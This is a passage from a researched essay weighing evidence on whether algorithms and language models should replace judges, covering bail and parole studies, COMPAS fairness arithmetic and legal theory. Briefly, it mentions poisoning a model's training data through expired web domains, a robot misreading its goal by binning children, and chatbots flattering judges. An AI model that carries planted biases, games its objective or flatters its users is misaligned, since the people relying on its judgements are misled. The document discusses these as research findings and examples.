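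These results are unusually consistent for psychology, but the formulas' advantage is modest, and in a large share of the studies they and the experts did about equally well. Very few of the experts were judges. Given the meta-analyses, I think it is reasonable to expect a good formula to predict at least as well as a judge, but not to assume that any particular formula does.

Meehl also described the main exception. If a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he broke his leg this morning, we should ignore the formula. A judge who hears that the shoplifter missed court because she was in hospital is in a similar position. It is unclear how often judges find facts that justify ignoring the formula, and how often they react to facts that only seem important.

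### How consistent judges are

The best-known evidence against judges comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published a study of more than 1,000 parole decisions that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. According to Columbia Business School's *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking*, the judges granted 65% of requests just after a snack or lunch break. The rate then fell gradually, sometimes to zero, and returned to 65% after the next break. Many people concluded that hunger made the judges less likely to grant parole.

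The fall in the parole grant rate during a session is evidence of judges' fatigue only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), Weinshall-Margel and Shapard doubted that the order was unrelated. They collected another 227 decisions from 12 hearing days and interviewed lawyers and a parole judge. One of their objections was that prisoners with lawyers were more likely to appear soon after a break. If having a lawyer helps, the grant rate would fall during a session even with judges who never got tired. Andreas Glöckner argued in 2016 that rational judges trying to finish a session on time could also produce a similar pattern.

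In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two authors of the first study, analysed new data on 804 rulings from the same setting. The grant rate fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on, a weaker effect than in the first study, where it fell to under 10%. The decline remained when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. Officials also told the researchers that the prison service set the order of cases at random. The researchers found little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length.

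I think the order effect is probably real but much smaller than the famous version. The new study isn't independent, since it shares two authors with the old one, and we can't tell from it whether the cause is hunger, tiredness or bad mood. For the argument from error, the size of the effect matters more than its cause, and a fall of 30 percentage points for no legal reason would still be a lot of noise.

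Meier and colleagues then used this noise to study bias, which is usually much harder to measure. If the order of cases is arbitrary, prisoners heard early and late should be alike except that more of the early ones got parole, so the researchers could compare how many in each group went back to prison. They estimate that raising a prisoner's chance of parole by 1 percentage point lowers the chance of a return to prison by 0.6 points. This suggests that the judges were too strict in borderline cases, at least if the aim is to keep people from returning to prison. The exact figure should be treated with caution, because it implies that 100 extra grants of parole would prevent about 60 returns, and only about half of the prisoners who served their full terms returned at all.

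The authors suggest making judges take more breaks, which would be a cheap remedy. A supporter of replacement could reply that breaks deal with only one source of noise, and there seem to be many others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which judges and jurors showed hindsight bias, relied on irrelevant numbers as anchors, or favoured their own group. They also report extreme differences between judges in randomly assigned asylum cases. Experiments with invented cases may exaggerate such effects, and *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* points out that most of this research has used simulated juries, not professional judges.

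Judges also seem to use less information than they think they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton (2001), in which a simple rule with two factors best matched the decisions of 75.5% of participants. US federal judges who decide whether two trademarks are confusingly similar have official tests with up to 13 factors, but the outcomes appear to depend on two. Simple rules like these can work surprisingly well, but many judges' apparent reliance on them weakens the claim that judges should keep the job because they weigh everything about a case.

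*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a much larger scale, using 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas. In each case, one of 21 magistrates decided whether to demand money or release the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. They set aside the decisions that no good tree could explain. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree of at most five levels could then reproduce at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

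But the magistrates used different trees. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. When similar cases were matched, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, and different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. The shoplifter from the bail hearing is 21, so in Houston her release could depend heavily on which magistrate was working that day.

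Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases. Two magistrates who ignored the facts and refused at that rate would agree about 71% of the time, rather than 55%, so the matched cases were probably not typical of the whole caseload. The gap between 76% and 55% is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

The unexplained decisions made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them, and every decision in the sample involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county that the dataset didn't include, or details that came up at the hearing. These look a lot like Meehl's broken-leg cases. A supporter of replacement can use this study to argue that judges are already algorithms, only worse ones because each runs a different program. But an algorithm with only the county's data would have gone wrong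 in many of the cases where the magistrate knew more. This is partly why Manchanda and colleagues don't want to replace judges.

### The New York bail study

Evidence that judges are inconsistent doesn't show that a machine would be more accurate. In the most influential attempt to show that it would be, a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail judges in New York City with a machine-learning program. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain how the study handled two problems that make such comparisons hard.

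The smaller problem is that judges may have aims other than preventing missed court dates and new arrests. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk or may have had another aim. Bail suited the researchers because the law allowed judges to consider only a narrow set of risks. The comparison between judges and algorithms would be much less clear in sentencing, where a judge may also want to punish.

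The larger problem, as with the shoplifter, is that nobody learns how jailed defendants would have behaved. The judge may have jailed them because of something that isn't in the file. If so, assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same age and record makes the algorithm look better than it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the differences between judges. The courts assigned cases at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one saw similar people. With some invented numbers, the method works roughly like this:

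1. Each judge hears 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 120 of them fail, meaning that they miss court or get arrested. The strict judge releases 800, and 105 of them fail.
2. The algorithm chooses 100 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 900. It uses only information from before the hearing.
3. The lenient judge really did release all 900, so researchers know how each of them behaved. Suppose that 40 of the algorithm's 100 choices were among the 120 who failed.
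4. That leaves 80 failures among 800 released defendants. The strict judge also released 800 but had 105 failures.

The algorithm beats the strict judge in this example, and the comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved. But the method only works when the algorithm jails more people than the lenient judge did. If the algorithm would release someone whom even the most lenient judges jailed, there is no record of how that person behaved after release. For those defendants, the researchers simulated outcomes under various assumptions about what the judges had seen.

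The simulations suggested that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Racial disparities could fall at the same time, though fairness can be measured in several conflicting ways.

The study also found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk ones as dangerous when the charge was serious.

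I think the most striking result is that a second program, which the researchers trained to imitate the judges, did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The program presumably copied their biases but not their noise, so this is a real case like the burglary example, in which removing noise was enough to improve decisions.

The gains are simulated, and both figures are maximums. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing human decisions where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether replacing all of the decisions was also better depended on how one weighs jailing people against releasing them. So the New York data support replacing some decisions much more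 strongly than replacing all of them.

### Newer comparisons and weaker algorithms

The Public Safety Assessment, the points table that scored the shoplifter, is far simpler than the program in the New York study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 analysis of the table by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, which used data from the first randomised field trial of such a tool with judges. Judges could release defendants on a signature or require a small or large cash bond. On its own, the tool misclassified more defendants than unaided judges did, and it was more likely than they were to recommend cash bail for people who would not have reoffended.

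This contradicts the claim that algorithms err less than people on the same task, at least for this algorithm. It fits what we know about the accuracy of such tools. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to fail than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. In a review of six pretrial tools, the values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The tools are useful, but they rank roughly three in ten of these pairs in the wrong order.

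Many of the scores also have a circular element, because studies often count a new arrest as a failure, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. Missed court dates are a better test, because courts record them in much the same way for everyone.

Laboratory experiments have given mixed results too. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that ordinary people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. But their participants learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges usually don't. People did considerably worse in later experiments without this feedback. Their task was still easier than a judge's, because they saw only a short list of relevant facts, without a moving victim statement or a badly written police report.

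Researchers have recently begun to ask which judges do better than an algorithm, instead of treating judges as a group. In a 2025 study of judges who can override an algorithm, Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that some judges beat its recommendations. Those judges seemed to make good use of details the algorithm didn't have, while weaker judges seemed to respond badly to the same kind of details. If that holds elsewhere, a court that replaced every judge with such an algorithm would improve on its weak judges' decisions but do worse than its best judges.

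### Language models as judges

Unlike these programs, language models can apply a precedent, an earlier decision that courts are expected to follow. Since 2025, researchers have therefore been testing them with experiments that lawyers designed for human judges.

In the original experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case and asked whether to uphold the lower court's decision. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not, and a weak precedent either supported the lower court's decision or didn't. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than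 the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and didn't mention what the defendant was like.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. They tried to prompt the model into behaving more like the human judges and failed. They call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules and ignores everything else. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had found that 91 students from elite law schools, like the model, followed the precedent and ignored sympathy.

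This contrast is limited evidence, because only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions of the case. Klerman and Spamann (2022) did not find the sympathy effect in a larger experiment with 61 federal judges, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. Those judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law should apply to a car accident. Sympathy made no detectable difference, and there was at best weak evidence that the law did. For defenders of human judges, how little the law seemed to matter may be more worrying than any effect of sympathy.

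Posner and his collaborators later gave the car accident case to a newer model, GPT-5. The human judges had reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law. GPT-5 followed the law every time and made no mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. "Mistake" here means a departure from the law. That definition is fair when a rule clearly determines which state's law applies, but less fair when the law gives only a loose standard, because a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion that the law allows.

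I think the argument from error again lacks a correct answer to measure error against. GPT-4o judged better than the federal judges if the right decision is the one that the precedent supports, but it may have judged worse if a good judge should sometimes let the defendant's circumstances count. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* excerpts a Washington Post column, which says the result shows either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

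Posner leans towards seeing experienced judges' departures from precedent as wisdom. In his lecture he asked whether anyone would want law students as judges, since they are formalists too. I don't find this very persuasive, because there are many other reasons not to want students as judges, and nobody has shown that the experienced judges' departures led to better decisions. He also objected that a model's stated reasons may not be the real basis for its decision. That is a serious problem, but people in the war crimes experiment also gave written reasons that left out the factor that seemed to matter most. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) concludes that AI should support judges and not try to replicate everything they do.

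### Models on harder cases

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested language models on cases with no agreed right answer, unlike a car accident case with a clear rule, where one would expect a machine to do well. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one human judge had dissented. Four language models wrote arguments for each side. Another 20 set-ups, including versions of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then acted as the judge.

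A good judge should be open to argument but shouldn't simply side with the better advocate. Each advocate was randomly assigned a side, so each would win about half the time before a judge who looked only at the merits. But the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won about 66% to 79% of the time with large commercial models as judges, and about 90% of the time with one open model, from DeepSeek.

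When Suttle and Lillis repeated some of the trials with the two sides in reverse order, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them, depending on the model. Some models tended to favour whichever side came first or last, while others were unstable without favouring either position. This closely parallels the Israeli parole hearings, with the order of the arguments in place of the order of the cases.

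The experiment had no human group, and human judges are surely also affected by good lawyers. The arguments were presented in difficult cases, where a slight influence could decide the outcome. An inexpensive partial remedy would be for a court to run the model twice, with the arguments in both orders, and accept the result only when the two runs agreed. The court would still need another way to decide the remaining cases, which would probably be the ones where judgement matters most.

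The evidence on sentencing is different. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. The researchers measured accuracy by treating the judges' average sentence as correct. This is a cautious choice, but it assumes that the judges as a group are unbiased and counts any difference from their average as a model's error. If judges are generally too harsh, a more lenient model would seem less accurate even when it was closer to the right sentence.

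Algorithms aren't guaranteed to be more consistent either. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models about the same invented cases ten times each. In one case, about discrimination at work, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded compensation ranging from $20 million to $325 million. Four of the five models were less swayed than people by the prestige of the company. They awarded about 1.6 to 2.1 times as much against a famous firm, while people awarded three times as much. But the human figures came from other studies with different cases, and Liu is a high-school student who used few runs, so I would treat this comparison as a hint. The range of Gemini's awards is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the human figures.

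Models may also pick up unwanted human habits. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) studied simulated jurors who chose a charge before and after reading a statement from the defendant. In a check on 25 of the cases with 12 people, the statement led both the people and the models to choose a more severe charge on average. This is weak evidence because so few people took part, but it is a reason not to assume that a machine starts from a neutral position.

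Most of these models date from 2025, and developers have since released better ones. I expect newer models to make fewer plain legal mistakes, but it is less clear that they will be steadier on hard cases. Suttle and Lillis found only mixed evidence that larger models, or ones that reason for longer, were harder to sway. They also warn that a weak model can look independent because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

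If every court in Harris County used the same model, the shoplifter's freedom would no longer depend on which of the 21 magistrates was working that day. But if the model were biased against people like her, she would face that bias every time, in every court. Somebody might even introduce the bias on purpose. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* described research by Google scientists in which spending as little as $60 on expired web domains was enough to plant a false fact in a model's training data. However, a shared bias should be easier to find than 21 separate ones, because researchers can give one model the same case thousands of times and change a single detail.

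## Who decides what counts as a better decision

Researchers can test a shared model for bias only if they know what an unbiased decision would look like. Similarly, the third step of the argument from human error, that institutions should use whichever decision maker errs less, requires knowing what counts as an error. Sometimes people do know. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives an example. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning program that was very good at finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which found them far less often. Anyone can check a prediction about a pipe by digging up the pipe, so it is hard to see what Flint gained from the change.

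Bail is different, because even the exact chance that the shoplifter will miss court can't settle whether a judge should jail her.

### The case for a right to better decisions

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that people have no general right to a human decision when the state hands out benefits or uses force against them. His argument covers decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which there is plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare claims, but not most trials.

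Huq thinks accuracy doesn't support such a right, because machine tools often make fewer mistakes overall than people on tasks that either could do. (The evidence on bail tools is more mixed.) He doesn't think dignity clearly favours people either. A defendant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger discuss her faults in public and perhaps take a dislike to her, and a machine would spare her that. He thinks the hope that a human will show mercy is a poor basis for a right, because mercy is by definition something nobody is entitled to. He also points out that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the police stop people in the street or the US Supreme Court turns down appeals.

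The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom a housing programme refused to help after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq would rather see the agency fix its data, which helps everyone at once, than adopt the seemingly obvious remedy of letting everyone in her position reach such an official. He argues that we should look at all the errors a system makes, not only hers. If losers can appeal to a human, people with money and education will probably appeal more than people whom the machine has wronged. The reviewer will also believe some false stories, and each one may leave somebody in need without a home.

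This is a good argument for fixing the data but a weaker one against appeals. An agency can fix its data and also allow appeals, which are one way to discover that the data are bad. As in the earlier bail example with invented figures, even a reviewer less accurate than the machine can reduce total errors if the right people appeal.

Huq's main evidence that human review does harm comes from federal sentencing. Until 2005, judges had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. The Supreme Court then made the guidelines advisory. Differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. But we can't tell from inconsistency alone which sentences are wrong. Huq concedes in a footnote that deciding when a disparity is unjustified requires a view about why we punish.

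He ends by proposing a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that respects due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, restated this in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. If machines do better "along relevant dimensions", he argues, there is at least an initial case against insisting on worse human decisions. He expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He cites eBay as a sign of this, because it settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who have used the system are apparently more likely to come back than those who never had a dispute.

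eBay's customers mostly want their money or their goods, so it is fairly clear which dimensions are relevant. It is much less clear for two parents who both want custody of a child. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the whole style of argument that starts from how badly people decide, because decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations.

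Huq partly meets this objection, because he thinks machines should not make decisions that call for moral judgement or that give them nothing measurable to predict. This exception may cover more than it appears to, since somebody has to choose how much risk justifies jail, and that is a moral judgement within a decision Huq treats as suitable for machines. He could reply that officials should make that judgement beforehand, in public, and apply it to everyone. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people can settle such questions in advance.

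### Two kinds of fairness

Huq's standard for a well-calibrated machine includes equality, and the best-known attempt to check a court algorithm for it ended in disagreement. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only about 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

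Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that its ratings meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Police rearrested about 63% of the Black defendants and about 59% of the white defendants whom the tool rated medium or high risk.

Both sides had their figures right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how that was possible, with an identity that connects four quantities for any group of people:

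$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

- $p$ is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

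Northpointe defended its tool's positive predictive value, the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffended, while ProPublica criticised the tool's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it fails to flag 30% of those who reoffend. If half of the first group and three in ten of the second reoffend, the tool flags about 47% of the non-reoffenders in the first group and 20% in the second.

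| | Group where $p$ = 0.5 | Group where $p$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone whom the tool flags | about 583 | 350 |
| People flagged who don't reoffend | about 233 | 140 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | about 0.47 | 0.20 |

The third row follows from the PPV. If 350 reoffenders make up 60% of the people flagged, the tool flagged about 583 people. The last row divides the number of people flagged by mistake by the number who didn't reoffend. Someone who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as high-risk in the first group as in the second, although a flag is equally reliable in both.

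Better programming can't remove the conflict. If the designers set the false positive rate at 0.20 in both groups and kept the PPV at 0.6, the tool could catch only 30% of the reoffenders in the first group, instead of 70%. All three measures can match only in special cases, such as when the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool produces no false positives. In Broward County, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, and those rates may partly reflect where police patrol.

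Huq correctly says that going back to human judges would not solve this conflict. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for anyone who sorts people into two groups, and a judge who makes more mistakes has more of them to distribute. The conflict is still a problem for the better-decision argument, because errors can be measured in more than one way. A defendant who would stay out of trouble has most reason to care about the false positive rate, a judge reading the score wants to know the PPV, and a future victim would care most about the false negative rate. Huq favours minimising the total burden on racial minorities, which is a reasonable moral position but cannot be derived from the data.

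### When nobody is sure what to aim at

Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026) that the better-decision argument assumes we know what "better" means, and that engineers, policymakers and judges often don't. A legislature could vote on the COMPAS dispute as an ordinary disagreement, but Cox thinks this further problem would remain even if one person had the power to decide everything.

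Her title refers to Hercules, an imaginary judge in the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's 1975 article "Hard Cases". Hercules has superhuman skill, learning and patience. To decide a case, he works out which principles best fit and justify existing law as a whole, and applies them. Dworkin thought there was a right answer to nearly every hard case, even if ordinary judges could not be sure of finding it.

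Even a very capable machine usually has to be built with its rules or its objective fixed in advance, so anyone trying to build Dworkin's Hercules would first have to know what Hercules should do. They would have to decide, for example, whether he should follow the words of a statute or its purpose when the two conflict. Dworkin had his own answer, but many lawyers reject it, and a conscientious judge may be torn.

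Cox calls this normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do even when all the facts are known. A judge might know that the shoplifter has exactly a 30% chance of missing court and still not know whether 30% is enough to jail her.

She separates normative uncertainty from what engineers call value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to do what its users want. In a children's television programme she describes, children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again. The robot reasons that the room would stay clean without children, so it puts them in the rubbish bin. The children knew what they wanted but gave bad instructions, whereas a judge with normative uncertainty doesn't know what to ask for, even if she could give perfect instructions.

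Cox thinks the obvious solution, programming the machine to follow the most plausible theory of how judges should decide, fails in two ways. She illustrates both with a hypothetical robot judge. Her examples are abstract, but they apply to bail too.

Suppose the designers are torn between two theories. According to the risk theory, a court may jail people who are likely enough to miss their trial. According to the innocence theory, jailing someone for what she might do is a serious wrong. The designers think the risk theory is 51% likely to be correct, and in the shoplifter's case it permits either jail or release. A machine that follows only the risk theory might jail her. That would be a mistake, because both theories permit release and only one permits jail. Philosophers call release the dominant option here, since it is never worse than jail and might be better.

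Now suppose the designers are 90% confident in the risk theory, and that this time it favours jail. Under the risk theory, releasing her would be a minor mistake, with a cost of 1. Under the innocence theory, jailing her would be a grave one, with a cost of 50. The expected costs are:

$$\text{release: } 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9 \qquad \text{jail: } 0.1 \times 50 = 5$$

Release is the safer choice, although the designers think it is probably wrong. A machine that follows only the theory its designers favour can't take this into account, because they have discarded the information about how bad a mistake would be.

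The figures of 1 and 50 are invented, and Cox admits that real ones may not exist. Two theories of judging may not measure mistakes on the same scale, and some don't measure them at all. She says nobody has a general solution to this problem, but her objection doesn't depend on one, because the dominance example doesn't use a scale.

The objection also strengthens the complaint that machines don't treat people as individuals. A defendant may have some feature that matters only under a theory the designers rejected. A judge who hears the case may even realise that the rejected theory was better than it had seemed and change her mind, which a machine with a fixed objective can't do.

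Cox therefore thinks the debate should be more about how much to decide in advance and less about whether humans or machines are better. Drivers have to decide some things beforehand, such as not to swerve for squirrels, because they won't have time to think on the road. It is reasonable to decide even more in advance for a self-driving car. Courts usually have time, and part of their purpose is to face hard cases, so she suspects that they often have reason to decide less in advance.

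### What a supporter of machines can reply

The best reply starts from a point Cox accepts, that a court has to decide despite its uncertainty. If the state doesn't choose a theory, each judge will, and judges may simply follow the theories they prefer. That would be the mistake Cox finds in the robot. She suggests that wise judges take their uncertainty into account, but offers little evidence about how often real judges do so, and the Houston magistrates, who treated similar defendants so differently, give some reason for doubt.

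The reply is strong, but a mistaken theory in a shared machine would affect every defendant, just as a shared bias would. People who are confident in the theory will accept that risk, but those who are unsure have some reason to prefer variety among judges, even though it is unfair to treat defendants differently for no good reason.

A supporter can also propose a machine that tracks its own uncertainty. Cox describes related work by computer scientists, who have begun to doubt that engineers can ever specify an objective completely. In what they call an assistance game, a machine is designed to pursue a person's goals while uncertain what they are, so it acts cautiously and asks questions. A court could use a similar machine to decide the cases in which every plausible theory gives the same answer, and pass the rest to a judge.

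This would answer much of Cox's objection, and it could cover a lot of routine work. Someone would still have to list the plausible theories and say how confident to be in each. The machine would also have to detect when a case that looks routine isn't. Cox adds that such machines avoid fixing everything in advance only because they keep consulting people, which makes them closer to decision aids than to replacements for judges.

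Cox is hopeful about decision aids, even for moral questions. Language models now discuss ethics competently, whereas in 2020 Huq could treat moral reasoning as mostly beyond machines. Cox suggests that judges argue with these models to find flaws in an argument or principles that will conflict in a later case. No judge can work out a theory that covers every possible dispute, but a machine might help judges map their views and see where they conflict. Joshua Deahl, a judge on the District of Columbia's highest court, has already used ChatGPT to test his sense of what counts as common knowledge. Cox warns that a chatbot may flatter judges into overconfidence, that judges who rely on one may lose skills, and that the exercise might waste time.

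Her objection shows that "use whoever errs less" settles little until people agree on what counts as an error, but it doesn't show that humans should keep the job. In Catherine Taylor's case people do agree on what counts as an error, since nobody thinks a housing agency should act on a mistaken record. The rule helps less the more a decision depends on choosing between values.

### A law with no gaps left

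Someone might hope that these choices will eventually become unnecessary. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto who co-founded a company that predicts the outcomes of tax cases, described such a future in a 2016 article, "The Path of the Law", and called it the legal singularity. He argued that as data accumulated and prediction improved, uncertainty about the law would disappear and the law would be complete, at least for practical purposes. People might still dispute the facts, but once they agreed on those, everyone would be able to know the legal result in advance.

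Alarie's idea works well for some questions. Tax authorities often have to decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, and courts settle disputes about this by weighing many factors, such as who owns the tools and who sets the hours. A program trained on hundreds of past rulings can estimate how a court would classify a new worker. If its estimates are nearly always right, few people will bother to sue.

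H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, gave a reason to doubt that all law could become like this. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that legal rules have an "open texture", meaning that they have a core of clear cases and an edge where their words don't settle the answer. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Careful drafting can't remove all of this uncertainty, because lawmakers can't foresee every fact and, Hart added, haven't fully settled their aims. They have not chosen between the quiet of the park and the pleasure of the children who use it until a case like the toy car comes up.

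This is close to Cox's normative uncertainty, and better prediction removes only part of it. A program could learn that judges usually side with children and forecast that the toy car may stay. People could then know the outcome in advance, but only because judges had made similar choices before or the program had made one for them. Huq raises a related objection to Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who want machines to write detailed legal instructions for each situation. He says, in a passage Cox quotes, that their argument assumes the law has a single goal, such as efficiency.

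Equity, which Aristotle described as correcting a law where its general wording gives an unjust result, raises a different difficulty. In 1882 a New York teenager, Elmer Palmer, poisoned his grandfather, whose will left Elmer most of his property. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, and two dissenting judges thought that Palmer should inherit. The majority ruled in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) that he could not, because nobody should profit from his own wrong.

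A language model might well have reached the same result, because the principle is old and appears in many legal texts. So the case doesn't show that machines can't do equity. It is a bigger problem for the idea of complete law, because the statute had seemed clear until someone committed the murder. Many legislatures have since added the exception to their statutes, but they can write exceptions only for injustices that somebody has already noticed.

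The hardest test is a rule that is clear, predictable and wrong. For more than two centuries English lawyers accepted that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, on the ground that marriage implied her consent. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld a husband's conviction and abandoned the rule. A good program might have predicted the change, since lower courts had already been making exceptions, and the European Court of Human Rights held in 1995 that a defendant could reasonably have foreseen it.

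But such a program would have been predicting that human judges would reject the rule. If machines trained on past rulings had replaced those judges in 1950, there would have been no new human rulings to learn from. The machines would probably have kept acquitting husbands, and each acquittal would have been added to the data supporting the next. Parliament could have stepped in, and some people think only a parliament should make such changes, but it had left the rule in place for a very long time. The designers could instead have let the machines abandon a rule they found unjust. The designers would then have needed to give the machines some account of justice or trust them to develop one, and the public would have been relying on the machines' reasons as well as their accuracy.

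## Whether a decision needs someone who understands its reasons

One possible view is that a machine's reasons only have to be convincing for the public to rely on them. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that if software regularly beat human judges at writing opinions, people should in principle accept it as a judge, even if no human judgement lay behind the opinions. He offered this as a thought experiment, when no program could write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity.

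### A contest in writing opinions

Volokh's argument has roughly five premises:

1. What matters about a judge is the quality of the decisions and opinions, and not the process that produces them.
2. A machine only has to match the average judge it would replace, just as a self-driving car only has to match ordinary drivers.
3. On questions of law, the best measure of an opinion is whether it persuades expert evaluators who don't know who wrote it.
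4. Software persuades such evaluators at least as often as the average judge does.
5. Engineers can protect the software well enough against tampering.

He doesn't claim to know that software will ever pass the test. The evaluators might be ten retired judges, who would compare the program's opinions with those of ten average judges.

Volokh chooses persuasion as the measure of a court because lawyers disagree about which answers are correct, and a single lawyer often thinks that several are defensible. An evaluator can still say whether an opinion persuaded her that its result is correct by her own standard, which can include compassion. For disputed facts, he proposes a different test, which uses recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know who is lying.

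A program that can argue can also decide. It writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, estimates how persuasive each one is, and picks the result with the best score:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} P(M(r))$$

Here $R$ is the set of possible results, $M(r)$ is the most persuasive opinion for result $r$, and $P$ measures how persuasive an opinion is. If the best opinion for releasing the shoplifter would persuade 70% of evaluators and the best one for jailing her would persuade 60%, the program releases her.

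These invented numbers also show a weakness in the test. Most evaluators who read only the opinion for jail would have accepted it too, so persuading a panel isn't enough to show that an answer is correct. Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation well. They probably would resist crude appeals to emotion, but they may be less able to resist a program that argues better than any lawyer they have met. Showing evaluators the best opinion on each side would help. The members of a panel can also share a mistake, as English judges long did about rape within marriage. Volokh accepts that evaluators have biases, but replies that people choose human judges by equally imperfect means.

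Courts could not easily save money by using other programs to evaluate a program's legal reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, found that language models grading legal reasoning agreed with one another far more than with trained human annotators. The models also scored the hardest step too highly, that of deciding whether a restriction on expression was proportionate.

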